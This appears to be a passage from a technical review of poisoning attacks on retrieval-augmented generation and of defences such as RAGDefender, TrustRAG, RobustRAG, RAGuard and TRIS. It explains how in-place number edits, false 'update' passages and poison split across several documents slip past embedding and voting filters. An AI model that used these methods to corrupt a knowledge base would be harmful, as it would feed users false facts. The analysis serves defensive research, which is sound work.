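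| Targeted | Language model as classifier | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Universal | Perplexity filter | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Universal | Language model as classifier | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Universal | Similarity to the original passage | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

The rarity of edited passages partly explains the low precision, but not the low recall. The best detector missed 88% of the edited passages. Only the similarity check had the original text, and it failed because it measured how close the two versions were in meaning. An exact comparison would have listed the changed words.

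The attack results are based on only 20 to 30 questions per document. GPT-4o wrote the questions, people reviewed them, and a language model judged whether the attack had succeeded. With 20 questions, the fall from 95% to 50% would mean 10 correct answers instead of 19. That drop is too large to be chance, but the true accuracy after the attack could easily be 30% or 70%.

### Asking a language model to find the error

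The classifier in that experiment labelled passages as clean or poisoned. A more direct approach is to ask a model which statements are false, judging from what it learned in training. Iwamoto and colleagues tested this at Nikkei with GPT-5.4, which was given six examples and had no access to outside sources. The test set included 147 errors from the newspaper's published corrections, each fixable by replacing a word or number.

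GPT-5.4 did badly on these errors, with an F1 score of 10.6% for picking out the sentence with the error and 16.9% for marking the exact words. The errors had already got past the newspaper's own checks, so they are probably harder to detect than average. An attacker who wants a false figure to get past a filter would choose similar ones.

Iwamoto and colleagues also made 1,200 artificial test cases from articles published in December 2020. They automatically replaced a word or number in most of these and left 100 unchanged. On these cases, GPT-5.4 reached an F1 of 43.8% for sentences and 52.0% for exact words. When it marked a word as wrong, it was right 79% of the time, but it found only 39% of the errors. The articles were years old by the time of the test, so the model's knowledge gaps were not limited to recent events.

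The type of error made a large difference. In a parallel test on articles from Wikinews, a public news site, GPT-5.4 had these F1 scores for exact words:

| Type of error | F1 |
|---|---|
| Wrong number of digits | 70.2% |
| Wrong unit or period | 57.1% |
| Wrong name | 43.7% |
| Opposite word | 41.2% |
| Wrong character with the same sound | 40.8% |
| Wrong number with the right number of digits | 37.3% |
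| Wrong date | 34.0% |

It caught implausible errors most often. If an article gives the record for the heaviest person as 635 g instead of 635 kg, a reader can spot the error without knowing the record. Changes such as $15,000 to $15,500, or 30 days to 14, belong to the category it caught second-least often. Similarly, GPT-5.4 did best where the surrounding text revealed the error, as in a report that a chain had "decreased" from 306 shops to 693, and much worse where it needed outside knowledge. The experiments used only Japanese text, so scores in English may differ.

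Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, tested Gemini 3.0 Pro on 180 errors planted in 60 documents. It found 50% of them when it read one document at a time and 60% in small batches, a difference too small to mean much in a sample this size. In large batches, it found 2.8% and reported errors that did not exist. It caught 75% of the absurd insertions but only half of the semantic reversals, which are closer to a swapped "can" and "cannot". Parekh and colleagues recommend small batches and an automatic check that each reported error appears in the source text. Following this advice means running the model many times to cover a large knowledge base.

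Bayer (2025) reports a more encouraging result in *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles*. Every day for a month, he asked ChatGPT (GPT-5 with extended thinking) to find an error in Wikipedia's featured article of the day. It found at least one error that he considered valid in 28 of 31 articles. He confirmed 38 of the 56 errors it reported (68%).

The two kinds of result are compatible because Bayer asked for any error in a long article, while Iwamoto and colleagues wanted the model to find one particular error, as a defender would. Nobody knows how many errors the model missed in Bayer's test. ChatGPT can also search the web, so his result may not reflect the model's knowledge alone. His experiment suggests that such a model is useful for general maintenance of a public collection, but it does not show that the model would find a specific planted edit. Stronger models have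 appeared since all three tests and may do better, at least on public facts.

### Private facts, recent facts and contradictions

Broader general knowledge would not help a model check the shop's handbook. If the 30-day limit appears only there, it was not in the model's training data, and the model has no basis for choosing 30 over 14. An operator could set the model to reject every statement it cannot confirm, but that would remove most of the handbook.

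With recent facts, the model may hold an old value and mistake the new one for an error. In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) provide evidence on how models handle such conflicts. They injected one passage of at most 100 words for each question and varied how it treated the correct answer. One kind of passage only asserts the wrong answer. Another, their own DenialRAG attack, names the correct answer and dismisses it as a mistake. For a question about the number of episodes in a television season, for example, the passage gives 24 and calls the correct figure of 23 a misconception. A third, from the earlier CorruptRAG attack, presents the correct answer as outdated and the wrong one as the latest information.

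The team tested eight models on 100 questions from each of Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, keeping only questions that the system answered correctly without an attack. Denial worked very well on small models, with an ASR of 86% to 94% on Mistral-7B. On GPT-5.5, the newest OpenAI model in the test, it did no better than simple assertion:

| Passage injected (answers by GPT-5.5) | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
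|---|---|---|---|
| Asserts the wrong answer | 46% | 46% | 30% |
| Denies the correct answer | 44% | 44% | 31% |
| Presents the wrong answer as an update | 76% | 91% | 69% |

Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a stronger model can check a flat denial against its stored knowledge. A claimed update is harder to reject, because the model may contain the correct old answer but no information about whether it has changed. This explanation fits the results, though the experiment did not test it directly. The figures may also be somewhat too high, since an attack counted as successful if the wrong answer appeared anywhere in the reply, even when the reply rejected it.

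Explicit instructions can make a model rely more on its own knowledge. On GPT-5.2, AstuteRAG, which merges the passages with what the model already knows, cut the success rate of false updates from 80–91% to 4–8%, and denials fell to 8%. But false updates still succeeded for 52–77% of the questions on GPT-5-mini, and the defence made little difference on DeepSeek-V4-flash.

The method that succeeded almost completely on GPT-5.2 would probably also lead a model to reject true updates, because they have the same form as false ones. The experiment could not detect this because the older answer was still correct for every question. A model trained before July 2025 that trusted its own knowledge about the standard deduction would reject the correct $15,750 and keep answering $15,000.

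## Filters that compare embeddings

A false passage that looks normal on its own may still stand out among the other passages retrieved for the same question. An attacker who injects five passages to support one wrong answer usually has a language model write all five, and they tend to resemble one another more than genuine passages do. RAGDefender and TrustRAG look for such groups after retrieval, mainly by comparing embeddings. This works well against sets of fabricated documents, but changing a number in a genuine document hardly changes its embedding.

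### RAGDefender

Kim, Lee and Koo (2025) introduced RAGDefender in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*. It estimates how many of the retrieved passages are poisoned, then chooses which to remove.

For questions that one passage can answer, RAGDefender estimates the number of poisoned passages, N, by clustering. It starts with each passage as its own group and repeatedly merges groups that are close together until two remain. To choose which group to treat as poisoned, it finds the five most important terms in the fetched passages using TF-IDF, a score that rises with a word's frequency in a passage and falls with the number of passages that contain it. If more than half of the passages contain most of these terms, RAGDefender treats the larger group as poisoned. Otherwise, it treats the smaller group as poisoned. N is the size of the chosen group.

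Questions that need several passages require a different method, because the unpoisoned passages cover different subjects and do not cluster neatly. This method calculates each passage's mean and median similarity to the others, and sets N to the number of passages for which both figures are above those of the whole fetched set.

In the second step, RAGDefender ranks all pairs of passages by cosine similarity and keeps the top N(N − 1)/2 pairs, or one pair if N is 1. This is the number of pairs that N passages can form. Each passage i then gets a score:

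f(i) = Σ sim(i, j)²

The sum runs over the kept pairs that include i, and negative similarities keep their sign. RAGDefender removes the N passages with the highest scores.

Kim and colleagues give the example "Where is the capital of France?" with five fetched passages. Four each name a different city as the capital (Marseille, Strasbourg, Toulouse and Nice), and the fifth describes Paris as the heart of France. Clustering separates the four false passages from the fifth. The top terms are "capital", "France" and "city", and four of the five passages contain at least two of them, so the larger group is suspect and N is 4. Four passages can form six pairs, and the six most similar pairs all come from the false passages. The program removes those four. The remaining passage doesn't state that Paris is the capital, so the answering model has to supply that fact.

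The team tested RAGDefender against three attacks: PoisonedRAG, GARAG, which puts typing errors into documents, and a third that adds misleading text written by a language model. On Natural Questions, with 20 poisoned passages to 5 clean ones and GPT-4o answering, each attack succeeded for 3% of the questions, and the system answered between 73% and 75% correctly. In the same test, the attacks succeeded for 54% to 84% of the questions against RobustRAG, which answers from each passage separately. RAGDefender takes under a second per question and does not run a language model.

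Attackers who knew about the defence did only slightly better. When they made their passages as dissimilar as possible, the ASR on MS-MARCO was 15%, compared with 97% without the defence. Synonyms, paraphrasing and a mixture of methods gave 8% to 13%. RAGDefender was less effective in BlendedRAG, which combines embedding search with keyword search. With six poisoned passages for every clean one, it reduced BlendedRAG's average ASR only from 90% to 62%.

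The clustering method always removes at least one passage, even when all of them are clean, because each of the two groups contains at least one. This did little damage in the experiments, where accuracy without an attack fell by 2% with Gemini and did not change with the other models.

### TrustRAG

*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also uses clustering, but a language model then reads the passages. The clustering method, K-means with two clusters, places two centre points among the embeddings, assigns each passage to the nearer point, moves each point to the middle of its passages, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. A cluster is suspect if its passages lie very close together, with a cosine similarity threshold of 0.85.

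K-means produces two clusters even when only one passage, or none, is poisoned. TrustRAG therefore also measures how much wording the passages in a cluster share, using ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.25. Clean and poisoned passages usually share little wording, so this check protects mixed clusters from removal.

In the second stage, the answering model generates text about the question based on its training data. It combines this text with the remaining passages, leaves out irrelevant or conflicting ones, and chooses whether to base its answer on the passages or on the text it generated.

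The team tested TrustRAG against four attacks: PoisonedRAG, instructions hidden in documents, readable texts optimised to mislead the system, and a denial-of-service attack. The table gives the PoisonedRAG results on Natural Questions, with Llama-3.1-8B answering from five fetched passages. The F1 scores are for the BGE embedding model.

| Poisoned passages per question | F1 of the cluster filter | ASR: no defence | ASR: cluster filter only | ASR: both stages |
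|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 73% | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.90 | 93% | 2% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.97 | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| 4 | 0.91 | 98% | 19% | 1% |
| 5 | 0.98 | 98% | 6% | 2% |

The cluster filter finds almost nothing when there is only one poisoned passage, because one passage cannot form a cluster. Removing the wording check raises the F1 to 0.28, but the filter then also discards nearly half of the clean passages. Zhou and colleagues chose to keep the clean passages and leave the single poisoned one to the second stage.

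That stage depends heavily on what the model already knows. Even with enough poisoned passages to fill all five places, the full system answered 83% of the questions correctly, and most of those answers must have come from the model's own knowledge. The model has no such knowledge of private facts like the shop's 30-day limit.

Clean passages that correctly report the same fact can also form a tight cluster, and the cluster filter cannot distinguish them from similar passages that an attacker wrote together. With no attack, it removed 12% of the clean passages from Natural Questions. Such removals probably explain much of the damage that TrustRAG did in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, where the added passages all supported the same correct answer.

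### Why an edited passage does not stand out

These filters rely on poisoned passages being more similar to one another than clean ones are. Kim and colleagues measured this on MS-MARCO, where the poisoned passages had an average cosine similarity of 0.976 to one another and the clean ones 0.309. The poisoned passages were so similar because a language model wrote them from similar instructions, and because each had to be close to the same question for the retriever to fetch it. An attacker can vary the wording, but five passages that answer one question with the same falsehood will still have a lot in common. The filters can therefore catch fluent fabrications that a perplexity filter would let through.

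An in-place edit does not create such a group. If an attacker changes "30" to "14" in the handbook, the number of passages stays the same, and the edited passage has almost the same embedding as the original. A filter that kept the original will nearly always keep the edited version. If the knowledge base also contains an FAQ page and a staff memo with the correct limit, those two may be the most similar pair, and RAGDefender could remove one of them.

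An attacker might instead inject an edited copy and leave the original in place. The two would then be the most similar pair among the fetched passages. If RAGDefender correctly estimates that one passage is poisoned, it keeps only this pair and gives both passages the same score, so the formula does not favour removing the false one.

### How far a changed number moves an embedding

The later version of Patil's RAGShield paper compares 174 pairs of original and edited passages and finds a mean cosine similarity of 0.9989. A detector that flags pairs with a similarity below 0.95 catches none of them. The size of the false amount has little effect on the similarity. Changing $22,500 to $72,500 gives a similarity of 0.9998, above the set's mean.

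Patil repeated the comparison with 100 pairs made from real IRS documents. The mean similarity was 0.9996, and even the most visible edit scored 0.9974. That score is 0.0026 below 1, about a twentieth of the difference the detector needs.

These measurements also limit how much an edit can affect a clustering filter. If p and p′ are the embeddings of the original and edited passages, scaled to length 1, the distance between them is

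‖p′ − p‖ = √(2(1 − cos(p, p′)))

and for the embedding r of any other passage,

|cos(p′, r) − cos(p, r)| ≤ ‖p′ − p‖

An original passage and its edited version with the average similarity of 0.9989 are 0.047 apart, so the edit can change the passage's similarity to any other passage by at most 0.047. If the original had a similarity of 0.31 to a clean passage, the edited version will score between about 0.26 and 0.36, far below the 0.976 typical of poisoned passages. The same limit applies to the passage's similarity to the question, so the retriever will usually still fetch it.

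An operator who has kept the original could lower the detector's threshold to 0.0001, but many honest corrections and changes of wording would also cross it. An exact comparison of the two texts needs no threshold.

Patil also reimplemented TrustRAG and tested it on 100 attacks that falsified numbers in synthetic documents. The attacks succeeded 89% of the time, and 84% of the time when they replaced existing documents. These results fit the measurements, but the reimplementation concentrated on comparing embeddings, so they may not show what TrustRAG's second stage would have caught.

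### A bound with a gap in its proof

Patil offers a theorem to explain the small changes. If an edit alters t of the n tokens in a document d and produces d′, the theorem limits the distance between their embeddings e(d) and e(d′):

‖e(d′) − e(d)‖ ≤ (t/n) · B

Here B is the most that any one token's vector can change. Altering one token in a 100-token passage could move the embedding by at most B/100, and by less in a longer passage.

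The proof assumes mean pooling, in which the embedding is the average of the vectors that the model computes for the individual tokens:

e(d) = (1/n) · Σᵢ hᵢ

Subtracting one average from the other cancels the vectors of all unedited tokens. At most t differences remain, each no larger than B, and dividing by n gives the bound.

But the vectors of the unedited tokens do not generally cancel. Embedding models of this kind use attention, a mechanism that mixes information from the surrounding tokens into each token's vector. This is how a model can give "bank" one vector beside "river" and another beside "loan". Changing "15,000" can therefore alter the vectors for "deduction", "single" and every other word in the passage. If b is the most that an unedited token's vector can change, the correct bound is

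‖e(d′) − e(d)‖ ≤ (t/n) · B + ((n − t)/n) · b

Suppose one token in a 100-token passage is edited, and each of the other 99 vectors can move by b, where b is 5% of B. The limit is then about 0.06B, six times what the theorem allows, and it no longer shrinks towards zero as the passage gets longer. The theorem's conclusion may still be roughly right if b is tiny, but checking that would require measuring b.

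Some embedding models use the vector of a single token, often the last one, instead of mean pooling. In these models, editing any other token affects the embedding through attention. The proof leaves attention out, so its assumption would imply that such an edit has no effect.

The measurements do not test the theorem, because the theorem limits the distance ‖e(d′) − e(d)‖, while the tables report 1 minus the cosine similarity. For an average pair, 1 minus the cosine similarity is 0.0011, while the distance between the embeddings, scaled to unit length, is 0.047, about 43 times as large. A detector with a threshold of 0.05 would miss the average pair on either scale, but only narrowly on the distance scale.

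Patil also reports an average "sensitivity gap" of 1,459, meant to show how much more the amounts change than the embeddings do. In the theorem, the gap is a dollar amount divided by an embedding distance, so it depends on the currency unit. An edit of $500 that moves the embedding by 0.001 has a gap of 500,000, or 50 million if the amount is measured in cents.

The paper's introduction compares percentages instead, which removes the problem with units, but the result still depends on the choice of edits. Changing $15,000 to $15,500 is a 3.3% change, which gives a gap of about 30 at the average similarity. Changing $22,500 to $72,500 is a 222% change, which gives a gap of about 11,000 at a similarity of 0.9998. An average over such values depends more on which false amounts the tester picked than on the embedding model.

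None of these faults affects the similarities themselves, which show that a single false number is far below the detection threshold for the embeddings and passages tested. This result does not establish that the same holds for every embedding model, or that longer passages always hide an edit better.

### The first version's detector

In the first version of RAGShield, Patil claimed the opposite, that a detector based on embeddings could catch a change from $15,000 to $15,500. The abstract credits this to a contradiction check, which flags a new document if its similarity to an authoritative one is between 0.55 and 0.92. The idea is that such a document covers the same subject but says something different. The body of the paper credits a second check, which flags a document if its similarity to the average embedding for the topic is below 0.70.

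The similarities in the later version rule out both explanations. An edited copy's similarity to the original is 0.9989, well above 0.92, so the original does not trigger the contradiction check. A different authoritative document on the subject might trigger it, but would almost always do so for an unedited copy too. The edit can shift the similarity to the topic average by only a few hundredths, so it would rarely change the result of the second check either.

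The first version reports an ASR of 0% and no false positives, but its main results have no separate row for subtle changes to numbers. The embedding checks also ran only on newly added documents, and the test set, as described, adds 63 attack documents but no clean ones, so a check that flagged every new document could have achieved the same result.

One experiment in the first version had already suggested the opposite. Patil replaced 20 stored documents with copies in which a single number had changed, such as 1788 to 1789. The mean similarity was 0.9964, and the attack succeeded for 17.5% of the test questions. The checks did not run on these documents because the system treated them as part of its trusted collection, but Patil acknowledges that the changes were too small for the thresholds to catch anyway.

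The later version includes a baseline, labelled "v1", that uses only embeddings to detect attacks. This baseline missed 79 of the 100 attacks on synthetic documents, including 96% of the subtle number changes in new documents and all of the in-place edits. Nearly all of the 21 attacks it caught involved outdated amounts, where the attack also changed the year. The later version therefore compares the extracted numbers with a registry of known claims.

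A similar baseline stopped 18% of the 430 attacks on real IRS documents. Something other than the changed number probably triggered it, since none of the 100 measured pairs from those documents came near the threshold.

The first version's comparison with RAGDefender is also unreliable because Patil simulated RAGDefender as a filter that removes passages far from the centre of the fetched set. The real RAGDefender removes passages that are unusually close to one another, so the simulated version's high ASR is not evidence against the real one.

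### Negation, names and newer models

Evidence from other researchers, most of it indirect, suggests that the problem is not limited to dollar amounts or to one embedding model. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) takes a long sentence about funding for a grant programme and changes "may be available" to "may not be available". The two versions have a cosine similarity of 0.98 with SONAR, a model that embeds whole sentences. A different two-word change, which left the sentence affirmative, gave 0.96, so a threshold that caught the reversal would also have caught the milder change. This is only one example, and "not" might have more effect in a shorter sentence.

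Kim and colleagues describe a poisoned passage that RAGDefender missed. It places the town of Berne, New York, in Saratoga County, while the genuine passage places it in Albany County. They attribute such misses, about 3% of the poisoned passages, to close similarity to genuine text. The false passage was a new document with its own wording, so the example shows that a wrong name can get through, but not how far swapping a name moves an embedding.

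*Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) may help explain why the embeddings of $72,500 and $22,500 are so similar. The study embedded numbers on their own and compared the similarity of each pair's embeddings with how alike the numbers looked and how close they were in value. For 19 of 24 models, embedding similarity followed written form more than value. The two dollar amounts differ by $50,000 but share all digits except the first. However, the overall correlations were low, and the result may not hold for numbers inside a passage.

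In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested whether embeddings capture what a number means for a question. They wrote 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", one answer gives an investor a 20% stake and the other a 5% stake. A model chose correctly if its embedding of the correct answer was closer to that of the question. The 13 models chose correctly 54% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%.

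This test differs from comparing an original with its edited version, because a model could give the two answers clearly different embeddings and still place the wrong one closer to the question. But the result suggests that a retriever will seldom rank a passage higher because its number is right.

Embedding models built on large language models averaged 56%, against 51% for older types. Their advantage was largest for short numbers. NV-Embed-v2 reached 74% on decimals such as 0.8, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B reached 70% on percentages such as 8%. The same two models scored 50% and 53% on four-digit numbers with a comma, such as 3,035. Amounts like $15,000 are also written with a comma, so even these newer models would probably do little better than chance on the standard deduction.

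## Comparing what the retrieved passages say

Changing "30 days" to "14 days" barely affects a passage's embedding, but it changes the answer a model takes from the passage. Some defences therefore compare the answers the model takes from different passages. If four passages lead it to "30 days" and one leads it to "14 days", the system can answer "30 days". This only helps when several of the retrieved passages contain the relevant fact.

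### RobustRAG

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. A poisoned passage therefore can't affect the answers the model draws from the other passages.

For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG takes a majority vote. Free-form answers are harder to count, since "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG ignores replies of "I don't know", extracts the keywords from the other answers, and counts each keyword at most once per answer. It keeps the keywords whose count is at least

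μ = min(α · n, β)

Here n is the number of passages that produced an answer. For short answers, the team set α to 0.2 and β to 3. If ten passages all produce an answer, μ is 2, so a keyword that comes from only one of them drops out. The model then answers the question again, using only the surviving keywords.

Another version has the model read each passage separately, then adds up the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next token. No probability can exceed 1, so one passage can add at most 1 to any token's total.

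### What the certificate guarantees

For some questions, Xiang and colleagues can prove that RobustRAG's answer stays correct whatever an attacker writes in up to k′ of the k retrieved passages, even if the attacker knows the defence, the model and the question. They call this certifiable robustness.

For a majority vote, the proof is short. Leave out the k′ passages that the attacker controls and count the votes from the clean ones. If the leading answer has v₁ votes and the runner-up has v₂, the leading answer is safe when

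v₁ − v₂ > k′

because the attacker can add at most k′ votes to the runner-up.

The team tested this with ten passages, one of them poisoned, using Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. They could certify a correct answer for 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions about current events, but only 31% to 38% when such questions needed a short written answer. On Natural Questions, they certified 26% to 36%, while the system answered 53% to 62% correctly without an attack. Actual attacks did less damage than the worst case allows. PoisonedRAG-style passages produced the attacker's answer for at most 15% of the questions.

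The guarantee assumes that useful clean passages outnumber poisoned ones. When 5 of the 10 passages are poisoned, certified accuracy falls to zero. The certificate measures how well the defence holds up on a test set. An operator cannot compute it for a live question, because the calculation needs the correct answer and passages known to be clean.

Xiang and colleagues mostly study injected passages, which push the lowest-ranked clean ones out of the retrieved set. They also extend the certificate to passages altered in place, where it must hold whichever k′ passages the attacker alters. This requirement is stricter because altering a passage can remove a vote for the true answer as well as add one for the false answer.

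### Five passages, one poisoned

Suppose a customer asks how long she has to return her kettle. The retriever fetches five passages that all say 30 days: the handbook, an FAQ page, a staff memo, the receipt text and the website's returns page. An attacker then changes the handbook to say 14 days. Among the four clean passages, "30 days" gets four votes and no other answer gets any, so the margin is 4, well above k′ = 1. The system will answer "30 days" whatever the attacker writes in the handbook.

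Now suppose that only the handbook gives the limit. The other four passages cover packing, refund times, the location of the returns desk and faulty goods, so the model replies "I don't know" to each of them. The handbook therefore supplies the only vote, and editing it changes the winning answer from "30 days" to "14 days". There is no certificate, since the clean passages provide no margin, but the customer still receives the wrong answer.

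Counting keywords gives the same result. When only one passage produces an answer, μ falls to 0.2, so one mention is enough. The operator could require at least two votes, but then the system could not answer the question even when the handbook was correct.

Let m be the number of retrieved passages that state the fact before the attack. If an attacker injects j false passages without displacing any of these, the true answer wins the vote when m > j. If the attacker instead edits j of the m passages, the true answer wins only when m − j > j, or m > 2j. The table shows the votes for the true and false answers after one attack of each kind.

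| Passages that state the fact | One false passage injected | One passage edited in place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1, a tie | 0 to 1, false answer wins |
| 2 | 2 to 1, true answer wins | 1 to 1, a tie |
| 3 | 3 to 1, true answer wins | 2 to 1, true answer wins |

### Leaving out one passage at a time

Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, measure how much each passage affects the answer. (Other defences share the name.) Their system answers the question from all the fetched passages, then answers it again with each passage left out in turn. Each passage i gets a score:

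Aᵢ = (1 − sᵢ) + λ · max(0, ΔHᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of two answers, one generated from all the passages and one without passage i. ΔHᵢ is how much the model's uncertainty about its answer falls when passage i is removed. The team set λ to 0.5 and discarded the passage with the highest score. With five passages, the method runs the model six times instead of once.

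On Natural Questions with 10% of the passages poisoned, the test cut the attack success rate from 10.1% to zero, and the rate was also zero in every other defended run. But the attacks were weak even without the defence, and each setting had only 33 to 190 questions that could be attacked. The team has not yet tested RAGuard against PoisonedRAG or against several poisoned passages for the same question.

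One type of poison in the experiment reversed key facts in genuine passages, much like a fact-changing edit. However, the team counted an attack as successful only if the poisoned passage ranked above the genuine one. This suggests that the collection contained both, whereas an in-place edit replaces the genuine passage.

The formula also works less well when few passages state the fact. Its first term is high for any passage, true or false, that strongly affects the answer. If only the edited handbook gives a time limit, leaving it out changes the answer from "14 days" to "I don't know". RAGuard would probably discard the handbook, which stops the attack but leaves the customer without an answer. It would probably discard the unedited handbook too, for the same reason. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the test can remove a clean passage because the passage contains a unique fact.

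The test can even turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose the handbook gives 30 days, an injected page gives 14, and the model correctly answers "30 days". Leaving out the handbook changes the answer to "14 days", while leaving out the injected page changes nothing. If RAGuard used only the first term, it would discard the handbook. The uncertainty term might prevent this if the injected page lowered the model's confidence in its answer, but the team has not finished the experiment measuring how much each term contributes.

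Kumar and colleagues describe two more failures. If several poisoned passages agree, leaving out any one of them does not change the answer, so none stands out. If the true and false answers are very similar, such as dates one year apart, their embeddings may be too close for the test to detect the change.

### TRIS

Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, combine three filters, which they call layers. The system fetches 50 passages and can pass them through these checks:

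1. A clustering check sorts the passages into three groups by their embeddings and keeps the largest group.
2. An overlap check discards passages whose opening words closely match the question.
3. A knowledge check has a language model answer the question without any passages, then compares each passage with that answer.

The knowledge check compares each passage with the model's own answer, without using outside sources. It discards a passage only if the passage strongly contradicts that answer and shows no sign of reflecting a genuine update. If the model is unsure, the check keeps the passage. By default, this check runs only when the other two checks disagree.

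The table gives the results against PoisonedRAG, with five poisoned passages per question and GPT-3.5-turbo answering.

| | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR without a defence | 67% | 87% | 64% |
| ASR with TRIS | 3% | 14% | 4% |
| Correct answers without an attack | 76% | 74% | 82% |
| Correct answers under attack, no defence | 33% | 13% | 32% |
| Correct answers under attack, with TRIS | 74% | 58% | 76% |

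Most of the improvement comes from the overlap check, which on its own cut the ASR on Natural Questions from 67% to 4%. It works because this version of PoisonedRAG puts the question at the start of each false passage. Attackers who know this can reword the question, and the check then catches almost nothing. Against such attackers, the knowledge check lowered TRIS's ASR on Natural Questions from 32% to 15% and raised the share of correct answers from 43% to 61%. It also added 16 to 19 seconds per question, whereas running the other two checks and generating the answer together take about a third of a second. Bin Munir and colleagues did not test attackers who also know which models and thresholds TRIS uses.

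The knowledge check cannot help with private facts. When the team tested it on 10 questions about events after the model's training, it returned no verdict on any of them. This is sensible behaviour, because it kept all 50 clean passages, but the check would probably keep the edited handbook too.

The most relevant failure for small edits is one Bin Munir and colleagues describe, in which a poisoned passage imitated a genuine Wikipedia passage and differed only in the name that answered the question. It passed all three checks because it fell into the same group as the clean passages, did not repeat the question and gave a plausible name. They attribute most of the remaining 14% ASR on HotpotQA to such passages. An edited handbook would be an even closer imitation, since all but one of its words are genuine.

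### The argument from agreement

The case for trusting the answer that most passages support has four premises:

1. Several of the fetched passages state the fact.
2. Most of those passages are clean.
3. The passages are independent, so an error in one does not reappear in the others.
4. The comparison registers the difference between the true and false versions.

If all four premises hold, the majority answer is probably right. The first premise fails when a small edit changes a rarely stated fact. If only the handbook gives the time limit, there is no second statement to compare it with. The second premise also fails, because the only relevant passage is the poisoned one.

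This situation is common even with public facts, as it was for the Natural Questions queries in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. A company may also keep each rule in one place to avoid conflicting versions. The standard deduction is easier to protect, since a tax service could store the IRS announcement and several guides and news reports that repeat the figure.

Independence affects how much the extra passages are worth. Suppose each of three passages has a 10% chance of giving a false limit. If the errors are independent and always give the same false limit, the majority is wrong with probability

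3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or about 3%. If the FAQ page and the memo are simply copies of the handbook, the probability stays at 10%. An attacker's edits are not random, but the same problem arises. Copies made before an edit preserve the true value and can outvote the edited handbook. If the shop generates its FAQ page and memo from the handbook every night, however, all three will give the false limit by morning.

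RobustRAG usually satisfies the fourth premise for a changed number, because "14 days" and "30 days" produce different keywords. But different wordings of a true answer, such as "30 days" and "one month", can split its votes. And if an edit removes a condition, the model may abstain instead of producing a conflicting vote, because the passage no longer mentions the condition.

Relying on agreement between passages can also favour outdated information. After the standard deduction rose in July 2025, a knowledge base might have held one corrected passage and four outdated ones. A majority vote would have returned the old amount.

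### Poison spread over several documents

Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026), in *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, tested an attack on the second and third premises. They split the support for one false answer across five injected documents. Most of each document is harmless text on the subject, and about a fifth supports the false answer. Some documents only make the false answer seem plausible, while one states it more openly.

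The team tested 108 configurations, using two question sets, three retrievers, three retrieval sizes, three arrangements of databases and two answering models. They then used regression to estimate how much each factor changed the ASR on average:

| Change | Average effect on ASR |
|---|---|
| Adding a second database without poison | −8.4 percentage points |
| Poisoning the second database too | +11.0 points |
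| Fetching five passages instead of two | +7.6 points |
| Using a graph-based retriever instead of keyword search | −6.4 points |

The database figures suggest that two poisoned databases are slightly worse than one, by about 2.6 points. The second database was a copy of the same question set, so it added no new sources. It helped only while it contained clean passages that could compete with the poisoned ones.

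These averages hide some variation. For example, retrieving by embeddings gave some protection overall, but less on MS-MARCO when the system fetched five passages.

Pereira and colleagues did not test a voting defence, so it is uncertain how well one would work against this attack. Answering from each passage separately might help, because a passage that only hints at the false answer could produce "I don't know" on its own. But if the hints are strong enough, the attacker gets up to five votes, and RobustRAG offers no guarantee against that many when ten passages are retrieved. Leaving out one passage at a time would probably do worse, since the other four poisoned passages would still support the false answer. A defence that counts passages needs a way to tell whether they come from independent sources.

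Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, take the opposite approach and create the appearance of agreement within a single document, which presents the false answer as a recent correction endorsed by many authorities. The attack succeeded for 61% to 91% of the questions, depending on the question set and the model. These figures come from small collections, and the Natural Questions test had almost as many poisoned passages as clean ones. A majority vote should limit this kind of attack, because a document that names 15 authorities still gets only one vote, but Lu and colleagues did not test this defence.

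### Fetching more passages and weighting sources

Supporters of voting can reply that the system should fetch more passages. RobustRAG's certified accuracy rose as Xiang and colleagues increased the number from 2 to 20, though the gains shrank after 10 because lower-ranked passages added less relevant information. Extra correct passages also helped in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues.

Pereira and colleagues found that fetching more passages helped the attacker, because more of the poisoned documents reached the model together. Lu and colleagues varied the number of passages from 5 to 100 and found that the effect depended on the attack, although they ran each test only once. These results are compatible, because extra passages help the defence if they independently state the true answer but help the attacker if they bring in more poison. If the handbook is the only document that gives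 the time limit, the other 99 of 100 fetched passages give no answer to compare with it.

Larger sets also require more computation. With ten passages, RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as an ordinary system. The increase was less than tenfold because each prompt contained only one passage. With 50 passages fetched, Bin Munir and colleagues' simplified version needed 31 to 36 model calls per question, compared with the 51 that leaving out one passage at a time would need.

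Answering from each passage separately may also reduce accuracy on questions that require several passages. In one test on HotpotQA, the simplified RobustRAG answered only 5% of questions correctly, but a smaller repeat with the same setting gave 53%. Bin Munir and colleagues could not explain the difference. A better threshold raised the figure to 67%, so the 5% result is probably a poor measure of the method itself.

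Another option is to give trusted sources more weight. Each answer a would then get the score

V(a) = Σ wᵢ · 1[passage i leads to answer a]

where wᵢ is the weight of passage i's source. This can stop an attacker from winning simply by adding many documents to an untrusted source. The weights have to come from something the attacker cannot change, however. Xiang and colleagues do not use a passage's rank or timestamp for this reason.

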